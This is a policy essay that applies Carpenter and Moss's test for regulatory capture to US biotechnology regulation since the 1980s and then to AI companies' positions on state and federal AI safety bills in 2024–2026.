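An evaluator such as METR can criticize a company but cannot give it orders. The three federal agencies that took charge of biotechnology products in 1986 could refuse permits and impose fines, so companies had more reason to influence them. Critics have long argued that the industry captured these agencies, but they disagree about whether it pushed for looser or stricter regulation.

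Environmental and consumer groups say the agencies were too lenient with engineered crops. By contrast, Gregory Conko and Henry Miller, who was responsible for biotechnology issues at FDA from 1979 to 1994, argued in *The Frankenfood Myth* (2004) that large companies wanted excessive rules because their smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

### What counts as capture

It is easy to allege capture and hard to prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often infer it from the mere fact that an industry did well out of a rule. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

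1. A standard for the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that standard and toward what the industry wants.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive for regulatory capture is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that the regulators were captured.

Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Miller alleges entry-barrier capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hamper their competitors. The other critics allege what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, the rules are worse than they should be but still better than none. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rules or replaced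 them entirely.

The hardest part of judging capture is agreeing on the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the laws that Congress has passed. This is of limited help with crops, because the Plant Protection Act of 2000 directs the Department of Agriculture both to reduce the spread of plant pests and weeds and to "facilitate" trade in farm products. If the department makes things easier for seed companies, it may be captured, or it may be following the instruction to facilitate trade.

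The test will also miss some real capture, because lobbying often leaves no record. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations of capture are currently more common than missed cases.

### Monsanto's visit to the vice president

In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, then the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked for federal rules on engineered food. *Biotechnology Food*, a *New York Times* article by Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), describes the visit and quotes one of the four, Leonard Guarraia, as recalling, "We bugged him for regulation." Monsanto had no engineered food to sell yet, but its executives feared that a nervous public would reject it unless the government oversaw it.

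Either kind of critic can use this story, since it shows a company helping to choose its own regulation. But the visit came too late to explain why the government adopted the Coordinated Framework, which the White House had published that June. The Department of Agriculture had proposed its rules for engineered plants the same month and issued the final version a year later, so the visit could at most have affected the details of those rules.

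But Monsanto had been lobbying for longer than that, and an earlier meeting is better evidence of its influence. William Ruckelshaus, then the head of EPA, doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. According to people who attended, he agreed only when Monsanto executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticides. Ruckelshaus left EPA early in 1985, so the meeting took place well before the framework.

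If those people remembered correctly, Monsanto deliberately changed an official's mind, but they were recalling a meeting from more than fifteen years earlier. Monsanto was also not the only source of pressure. In 1984 a federal judge had stopped Berkeley's frost experiment, and a House subcommittee had questioned whether the RAC could judge environmental hazards. EPA might well have started reviewing field tests without Monsanto's influence.

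It is also hard to see how this harmed the public. Monsanto wanted regulation because it wanted people to trust its products, and review by an agency with legal power could serve both the company and its customers. Eichenwald and colleagues describe an October 1986 draft of Monsanto's strategy that proposed building support among senior officials and recruiting environmental and consumer groups as regular advisers. Eichenwald and colleagues mention nothing in it about keeping out rivals. Monsanto clearly had unusual access to the government, but on this evidence its lobbying in the 1980s was not capture.

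### The 1992 food policy

In the early 1990s, Monsanto's new managers, including Robert Shapiro, who took over its agricultural division in 1990, thought scientists had already resolved the safety worries. They dropped the slow work of winning over opponents and used the company's influence in Washington to clear the way for its products.

On 26 May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a new policy on engineered food as part of the Bush administration's campaign of "regulatory relief". Under existing law, a company needed FDA's approval to add a new substance to food unless experts generally recognized the substance as safe. FDA now presumed that most genes added to plants, and the proteins they produced, were similar enough to what people already ate to qualify for this exception. Each company would judge whether its own crop raised a special concern, such as a new allergen. FDA encouraged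 companies to consult it first but required neither consultation nor a label saying that a food was engineered.

Some of FDA's own scientists had objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist and one of 17 government scientists working on the policy, knew of studies showing that new genes could cause a plant to make unexpected toxins. He called the belief that there were no worrying side effects "the industry's pet idea" and wrote that, time after time, companies had no data to support it. Gerald Guest, who ran FDA's center for veterinary medicine, reported that he and his colleagues saw good scientific reasons to require tests and a government review of every engineered food before it was sold. Three toxicologists wanted at least limited testing.

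Critics also point to people who held positions both in government and at Monsanto. Michael Taylor was a partner in a law firm that represented Monsanto, joined FDA as deputy commissioner for policy in 1991, held that post when the 1992 policy came out, and later became a Monsanto vice president. Mickey Kantor, President Clinton's trade negotiator and a friend of Shapiro's, later joined Monsanto's board. These moves are grounds for suspicion but do not show what anyone did in office. In 1994 Congress's auditors investigated whether Taylor and two other FDA officials had conflicts of interest over a Monsanto hormone for dairy cows, and found no conflicting financial interests in its approval.

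FDA had a reasonable defense of the policy itself. Ordinary plant breeding can also produce toxins. Growers withdrew the Lenape potato, for example, around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural poison. FDA did not require approval for new varieties from ordinary breeding, so it was arguably treating similar risks alike. In 2000 a federal judge upheld the policy. The challenge had relied partly on the scientists' memos, but the judge ruled that an agency's leaders may overrule their staff.

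In practice, companies have usually consulted FDA. Eichenwald and colleagues reported in 2001 that companies had always submitted the information FDA wanted, and FDA has since completed more than 150 consultations. The crops on the market also seem to be safe to eat. In 2016 a National Academies committee that examined more than 900 publications found no substantiated evidence that these crops were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones.

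That reply is strong if the public interest means only that food should not hurt people. But nobody knew in 1992 how the crops would turn out, and the public also had an interest in having someone other than the seller check them. The policy shifted toward the industry compared with what several FDA scientists recommended, but it is less clear that it shifted compared with earlier practice, because FDA had never had a rule requiring approval of engineered crops.

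The remaining question is whether Monsanto caused the policy. Eichenwald and colleagues show that the company wanted it, had the access to ask for it and got it, but they do not trace any decision to a specific request. The Bush administration was loosening rules for many industries that year, so it might have done much the same for biotechnology without any lobbying. Still, Carpenter and Moss require only that industry's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, and that seems likely here. The 1992 policy is therefore a fairly good candidate for weak, corrosive capture, though the evidence is incomplete.

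The policy may also have hurt the companies it was supposed to help. Jeremy Rifkin, who had sued over the frost experiment, called its announcement "the turning point" in his campaign, and said mobilizing people would have been harder if FDA had required tests and labels. Even some industry executives later wished for labels, including Roger Salquist, who had run Calgene, the small company behind the first engineered tomato. In 2001, FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling an engineered food, but it never finished the rule. It reaffirmed the voluntary system in February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

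### Poorly watched field tests

Critics find a different kind of evidence in the Department of Agriculture's work. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates an engineered plant if it could be a plant pest. Originally, a developer needed a permit to grow one outdoors. From 1993, the developer could often notify APHIS before planting instead. It could also petition APHIS to stop regulating the plant, which would allow unrestricted planting.

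In December 2005 an audit by the department's inspector general found that APHIS often did not know where companies were growing experimental crops or what happened to them after the tests. The agency had not inspected fields of drug-producing crops as often as it had said it would. At two sites, large harvests of those crops had been in storage for more than a year without its knowledge.

The following year, traces of an experimental Bayer rice turned up in the American food supply, years after its field tests had ended. Foreign buyers restricted imports of American rice, and Bayer eventually agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. By 2008 Congress's auditors had counted six known unauthorized releases of engineered crops. Regulators concluded that none had harmed human health or the environment.

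APHIS clearly failed to control these plants as the law required. This is poor evidence of capture, because an agency can neglect its job without anyone asking it to. The auditors found missing records and missed inspections, not companies lobbying for them. Bayer and companies that grew rice for export would also have been better off if APHIS had watched the fields more closely. APHIS sometimes did punish companies. In 2002 the department fined ProdiGene, a small Texas company, $250,000 and made it pay to destroy about 500,000 bushels of soybeans that its drug-producing corn had contaminated.

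The department responded slowly to the audit, but by 2015 it had carried out all but three of the inspector general's 28 recommendations. One of those three was to start using a power over weeds that Congress had broadened in 2000, which later became important in court.

The number of crops APHIS has cleared, which critics sometimes also cite, is weak evidence of capture because the law makes a high approval rate likely. By September 2013, APHIS had received 145 petitions and approved 96, according to a 2014 report by the department's own economists. The Congressional Research Service explains that APHIS must stop regulating a plant once it finds that the plant is not a pest, even if the plant raises other concerns. If the law is too narrow, the fault lies more with Congress for writing it than with APHIS for following it.

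### Whether the rules kept out small companies

Miller told Eichenwald and colleagues that the agencies had done exactly what "big agribusiness" wanted. He thinks they should never have singled out engineered plants for special rules, because one can tell little about a plant's risk from the method breeders used to change it.

Regulatory approval is expensive. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large companies for CropLife International, an industry group. Bringing an engineered trait to market cost them $136 million on average, including $35.1 million (26%) for regulatory tests and approvals. That regulatory cost equaled about 0.3% of Monsanto's 2011 sales, but few universities or new companies could raise as much for a single crop.

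These figures probably overstate the burden of American rules. They include the cost of approvals in foreign markets, and the companies had an interest in reporting high costs. In 2007 Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and two colleagues estimated that getting a new engineered corn approved in the main markets cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. Even that cost would deter most small developers. The University of Hawaii and Cornell University won approval for a virus-resistant papaya in the 1990s, but few public institutions have followed them.

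The seed market is also highly concentrated. In 2018–2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, and Corteva, which owns the seed company Pioneer, supplied the seed for 72% of American corn acres and 66% of soybean acres, according to the Department of Agriculture. But the corn seed market was already highly concentrated when engineered seed was new, which suggests that the rules didn't cause the concentration. In 1997, the year after engineered corn first went on sale, four companies had 69% of North American corn seed sales. Pioneer alone had 42%, won mostly with conventional hybrids.

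Soybeans fit Miller's account better, since the four largest companies had only 47% of sales in 1997. But in those years companies also became able to patent plants, and Monsanto bought many seed companies so that it could sell its genes through them. In 2005 it also bought Seminis, the world's largest vegetable seed company, although very few vegetables are engineered. Vegetable seed companies merged without the pressure of expensive approvals, so approval costs were probably only one of several causes of the seed industry's mergers.

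Miller's case most lacks evidence of intent. High costs hurt small rivals whether or not anyone meant them to, and Carpenter and Moss do not count an accidental benefit as capture. Miller worked at the FDA for fifteen years and may have seen evidence that never became public. But the Monsanto executives who spoke to the *Times* said they had wanted to reassure consumers, and they had little reason to think first of rivals when no company had a product.

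Monsanto's later conduct also counts against Miller's view. If Monsanto had valued the rules as a barrier to competitors, it should have defended strict review of food in 1992, when it was well ahead of them. Instead, it wanted less review. Miller could answer that the rules at EPA and the Department of Agriculture were already enough of a barrier. He may be right, but he would need evidence that Monsanto had resisted loosening those rules. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter doubt more generally that the old account of powerful companies buying barriers to entry still describes most regulation.

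### Sixteen years to write one rule

By the early 2000s almost everyone wanted the Department of Agriculture to change its rules for engineered crops, but they disagreed about how. The existing rules covered a plant mainly if its developers had used a plant pest to make it. In the 1980s that included most engineered crops, because the usual method relied on genetic material from plant pests. Newer methods often did not, so a plant made with them could escape regulation whatever its risks.

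The inspector general wanted APHIS to use its broader power over "noxious weeds", a category that includes plants that harm crops, public health or the environment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts what followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2004 | APHIS announces that it may extend its rules to engineered plants that could be noxious weeds. |
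| 2005 | The inspector general criticizes APHIS for not having done so. |
| October 2008 | APHIS proposes a rule that includes weeds and receives more than 88,000 comments. |
| March 2015 | It withdraws the proposal. A second audit that year repeats the criticism. |
| January 2017 | It proposes a new rule that includes weeds but exempts plants that ordinary breeding could have produced. |
| November 2017 | It withdraws that proposal too, after only 203 comments. |
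| June 2019 | It proposes a third rule, which leaves out weeds. |
| May 2020 | It issues the final rule. |

The 2020 rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, along with new versions of crops whose combination of plant, trait and biochemical mechanism APHIS had already judged safe. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, and could ask APHIS to confirm it. For other plants, APHIS offered a quicker review. APHIS said openly that it wanted to reduce the burden on developers of low-risk plants.

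The 2017 withdrawal looks suspicious. When APHIS proposed the rule, it argued at length that its existing rules could miss dangerous plants. Ten months later it withdrew the proposal in a one-page notice, citing concerns that the rule would hinder innovation. The industry considered the replacement more favorable, according to the National Law Review's *USDA's APHIS Finalizes Plant Pest Protection Rule*. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA moves to streamline biotech crop approvals by updating 30-year-old regulations* (2019) reports that the industry had also been pressing for an update.

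But the proposal came out on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office with a promise to cut regulation. That policy could explain the reversal without any lobbying. The industry was also divided about the 2020 rule. The National Corn Growers Association welcomed it and hoped for further loosening, while a trade group for grain and feed companies thought it went too far and might disrupt exports.

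### Why the court annulled it

Farm, food safety and environmental groups sued. Two trade associations, one for seed companies and one for biotechnology companies, joined the case to defend the rule. Judge James Donato struck down the rule on 2 December 2024.

The first was that APHIS had not used its authority over noxious weeds. Donato held that the law did not require APHIS to use it. But APHIS had earlier described gaps in the old system, and it now asserted that the system worked well without explaining why those gaps were no longer a concern. Donato called such assertions "fiat untethered to a clear and sound analysis".

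The other reason was the exemption for plants that ordinary breeding could have produced. APHIS had relied on a 1989 report's conclusion that the risks of conventional crops were manageable, but had not addressed a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in the same record, which found no scientific justification for assuming that all such crops had acceptable risks. But Donato upheld the exemption for combinations that APHIS had already reviewed, and the agency's decision not to require field-test data, because there it had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed.

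The court found that APHIS had reasoned badly, which is different from finding that industry had captured it. An agency under pressure from industry might well ignore awkward evidence, but so might one in a hurry or under White House orders. The ruling also left APHIS free to adopt the same exemptions again if it explained them properly.

The judgment does help clarify what the public interest required. Congress had given APHIS a choice about weeds, which weakens the claim that the agency defied Congress by leaving them out. But two audits and APHIS's own earlier analysis had favored using the weed power, and APHIS moved away from that position toward one the industry preferred. This evidence makes capture plausible, but it doesn't include anything that ties the companies to the decision, such as a record of meetings between them and officials during the ten months of 2017 when APHIS gave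 up its proposal.

The 2020 rule also poses a problem for Miller's account. The Congressional Research Service reports that reviews under the rule took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants. That supports his claim that lighter rules help small developers. But the biotechnology industry's main trade association, which represents both large and small companies, went to court to keep those lighter rules.

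### The old rules return

APHIS went back to its pre-2020 rules, restarting permits in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Crops that had already benefited from the 2020 rule kept their status. At least 99 plants had received exemptions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, and more than 200 crops had gone through the 2020 process in some form, according to ASPB's *Policy Update*.

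Large and small companies now face case-by-case review again. In November 2026 APHIS asked for comments on Pioneer's petition to deregulate a corn that makes its own insecticide. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that APHIS, in its draft assessment, found the corn unlikely to be a greater pest risk than unmodified corn. Earlier that year APHIS cleared an American chestnut that a New York state college had engineered to tolerate blight, according to *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (ISAAA, 2026). The college first petitioned in 2020 and caused some of the delay itself by mixing up two lines of trees.

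APHIS is trying again to loosen its rules. Under the present system, a developer needs a new petition each time it inserts a gene into a plant, even if APHIS has already cleared the same gene in the same crop. In February 2026, APHIS presented a plan to end these repeat reviews and to reduce its own role when EPA has already approved a product, as it might with Pioneer's corn. The new rule reached the White House for review on 8 June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before taking public comments. That would save time but give critics less chance to point out contrary evidence beforehand.

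Separately, in May 2026 the department asked the public for ideas about a longer-term replacement, with replies due by 15 June. Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* lists questions about what compliance had cost under both the 2020 rule and the old ones. The department also asked whether either set of rules had burdened smaller developers disproportionately, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Any detailed figures from small developers could show how much of a barrier the American rules are, but not whether any large company wanted one.

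## Whether AI developers' support for regulation is capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government stop AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, from training dangerous models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Six weeks earlier, safety advocates had complained that a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

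Some critics say leading companies want rules their rivals can't afford to follow, as Henry Miller said of Monsanto. Others say these companies weaken or delay rules, as environmental groups said of the biotechnology industry.

### Rules that only giants can afford

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks on Amodei's plan: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses are starting to use.

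The accusation of regulatory capture predates the plan. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. That autumn the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, the latter then at Meta, said that big companies were exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". A year later he objected to the company's draft bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and Sacks thought this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

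Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own reasons to worry about startups, but he has a point about the number. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. At 10²⁶ operations the cost is about $140 million, which far fewer can afford, though both figures will fall as chips improve.

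His point about small custom models is weaker. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei's November plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A hospital that adapts a small model should therefore be exempt. But the exemption has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Dave Karpf suspects Amodei for a different reason. He argues that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, which would give it an advantage over other companies. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants stronger government enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

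David Sacks would rather leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In September he asked why developers needed government permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Each company can slow down alone, but antitrust law may stop them from doing it together.

### Rules that never arrive

Most experts who study AI policy seem more worried about weak rules than about excessive ones. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. They described several channels:

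| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct pressure | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
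| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These counts reflect what experts thought worth mentioning, so they show where to look for capture but not how much of it there is. They do suggest that lobbying records will miss much of it. For example, a company that persuades officials to think mainly about beating China may never need to ask them to drop a particular rule.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* makes that argument about the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. In June of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

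Voluntary agreements can also take the place of law. According to Basu, the White House accord of September 2026 made self-regulation Washington's official response to that summer's safety failures. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further.

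A company can also support a law whose details favor it. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal covered preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, much more fully than the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. If Congress passed such a proposal as written, companies would escape state rules immediately, before the federal rules meant to replace them had been written.

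In September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

### What the companies did about each bill

The developers have not acted as a bloc. The table lists the main positions they took on state bills.

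| Bill | Outcome | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Passed in August 2024, then vetoed | Anthropic won changes and then cautiously favored it. Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. |
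| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 after the governor weakened it | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version and also called for a federal law. |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Early versions also created a state agency and let the state sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the agency and concentrate enforcement on actual catastrophes. Legislators dropped the agency and largely limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

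Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A rule that also covered small companies would avoid this objection but invite Sacks's.

SB 53 requires much less. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits that would have started in 2030.

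New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. That version lowered the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later violations.

### The laws that bind now

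No federal statute specifically governs the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a fine, so the framework is no longer purely voluntary. But the company still writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

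The European Union's AI Act allows larger penalties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of nine months' revenue would be about $1 billion.

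Congress has mostly debated AI regulation. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees that summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of the most important was the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, which based a developer's duties on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

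By 4 December there were three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make models meet government standards. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

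All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Parekh points out that a bill will still need the president's signature.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which *Politico* obtained and published on 16 October, shows most clearly how a company can ask for regulation and still weaken it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

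Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and Bot Mutiny between them describe how the government would have had to proceed:

1. Evaluators assess the company and its models. They certify themselves, and the company may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result.
2. If they find an imminent risk, they report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
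3. To block the model, the department must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It must consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research but is much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

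The draft was also weaker than what Anthropic had proposed in public. In June the company had called for a system to rate and assign evaluators so that AI companies could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that federal preemption of state law "should be surgical", and the company had also said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

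An innocent explanation is possible. The Defense Department had tried to cut off Anthropic earlier that year, so the company had reason to want the courts' protection from a hostile administration. But those protections would have covered every developer, including a reckless one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Its head of federal affairs called the preemption language "not precise enough".

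Six weeks later, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. He also wanted the government to be able to block both training and releases. These positions nearly reverse the October draft. Either the criticism changed the company's position, or the company supports stricter rules in essays than in the texts it gives to legislators.

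### Lobbying and election money

According to federal lobbying reports, Meta spent about $26 million on all subjects in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic had spent $720,000 the year before. These totals don't show what each company lobbied for. Anthropic lobbied for transparency laws and for its October draft.

The election money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company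 planned to spend $65 million.

Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Companies and investors have therefore funded both sides, though much more of this money went to opposing regulation than to supporting it.

Brockman helped fund a campaign against a legislator who wrote an AI safety law, then argued in a November 2026 essay with Altman that AI developers should agree on limits to keep people in control. These positions are the hardest to reconcile, but they conflict less than they first appear to because, as Parekh notes, the essay gave government no role and proposed no enforcement. Other leaders made even vaguer statements that week. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement on human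 control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Who would pay for Amodei's five elements

Amodei's plan has five parts, and they would not all burden the same companies.

| Element | What the law would require | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | The smallest companies covered, relative to their revenue |
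| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | The same companies, and any developer whose model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors | Companies that don't already have them |
| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one | The leading developers |
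| Pacing | No training or release past a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Developers with weak safeguards, and those that publish their models' weights |

Sacks's argument about fixed costs applies best to the first three. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $50 million in revenue would pay 40% of it, one at SB 53's $500 million threshold would pay 4%, and Anthropic would pay less than 0.1%. A revenue threshold exempts the first company but still leaves one just above the threshold at a disadvantage.

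The speed limit is much harder to explain as a barrier to competitors. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, so such a wait could erase most of a developer's lead. Anthropic would be among the companies that lost the most, though its own voluntary wait is only 14 days.

The fifth element is more convenient for Anthropic. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing used for capabilities research or blocking models that crossed thresholds without adequate safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer. That is a good reason, but the option also favors a company with a large safety staff, and it could shut out developers of open-weight models, who cannot stop users from removing safeguards. Whether shutting them out is unfair depends on how dangerous their models are.

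Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, even though the essay also announced a six-week delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, since investors may have expected Congress to ignore the plan.

### Applying the capture test

A company can benefit from a rule that also serves the public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. Whether the ban was a good idea did not depend on the bootleggers' profits. Monsanto's lobbying for federal oversight in the 1980s was similar.

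Amodei's November plan passes a simple version of this test. It resembles what ARI and its allies requested in September, and a consumer group has no AI model to protect from competitors. The October draft fails because it lacked government-set standards and overrode state laws.

Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for capture. It requires a clear standard for the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused the shift. ARI's three requests can serve as the standard, although people who value faster innovation would reject it.

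Regulation has not yet shut small AI companies out of the market, as the accusation of capture claims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Congress has passed no such law, so Sacks is predicting capture that hasn't happened. No document shows that Anthropic chose the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to hurt startups, and European law already used that number.

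There is better evidence that companies weakened regulation. The RAISE Act became laxer after companies lobbied against the stricter bill, so all three parts are at least plausible. Hochul also had a reason apart from the lobbying to change the bill, since matching California's law spared companies two sets of rules. Because the final law is better than none, this is a fair candidate for weak capture.

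The evidence of influence is more direct in Europe. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that some of its suggestions appeared in a later text of the AI Act. But the final Act added separate duties for general-purpose models, so the company got only part of what it wanted.

Companies are much harder to blame for the lack of a federal law. Some have lobbied against one, but Congress was divided and the president opposed strict rules. The bills also became stricter during 2026. The FRONTIER Act dropped its preemption of stronger state laws within months, which is the opposite of what a captured Congress would do.

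### Rules that would be harder to capture

Some design choices would answer both accusations. A law could combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does, and have an agency revise the computing threshold as training gets cheaper. The law would also need a way to cover an unusually dangerous model from a small company. The agency could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, so that companies would have no reason to look for a lenient one.

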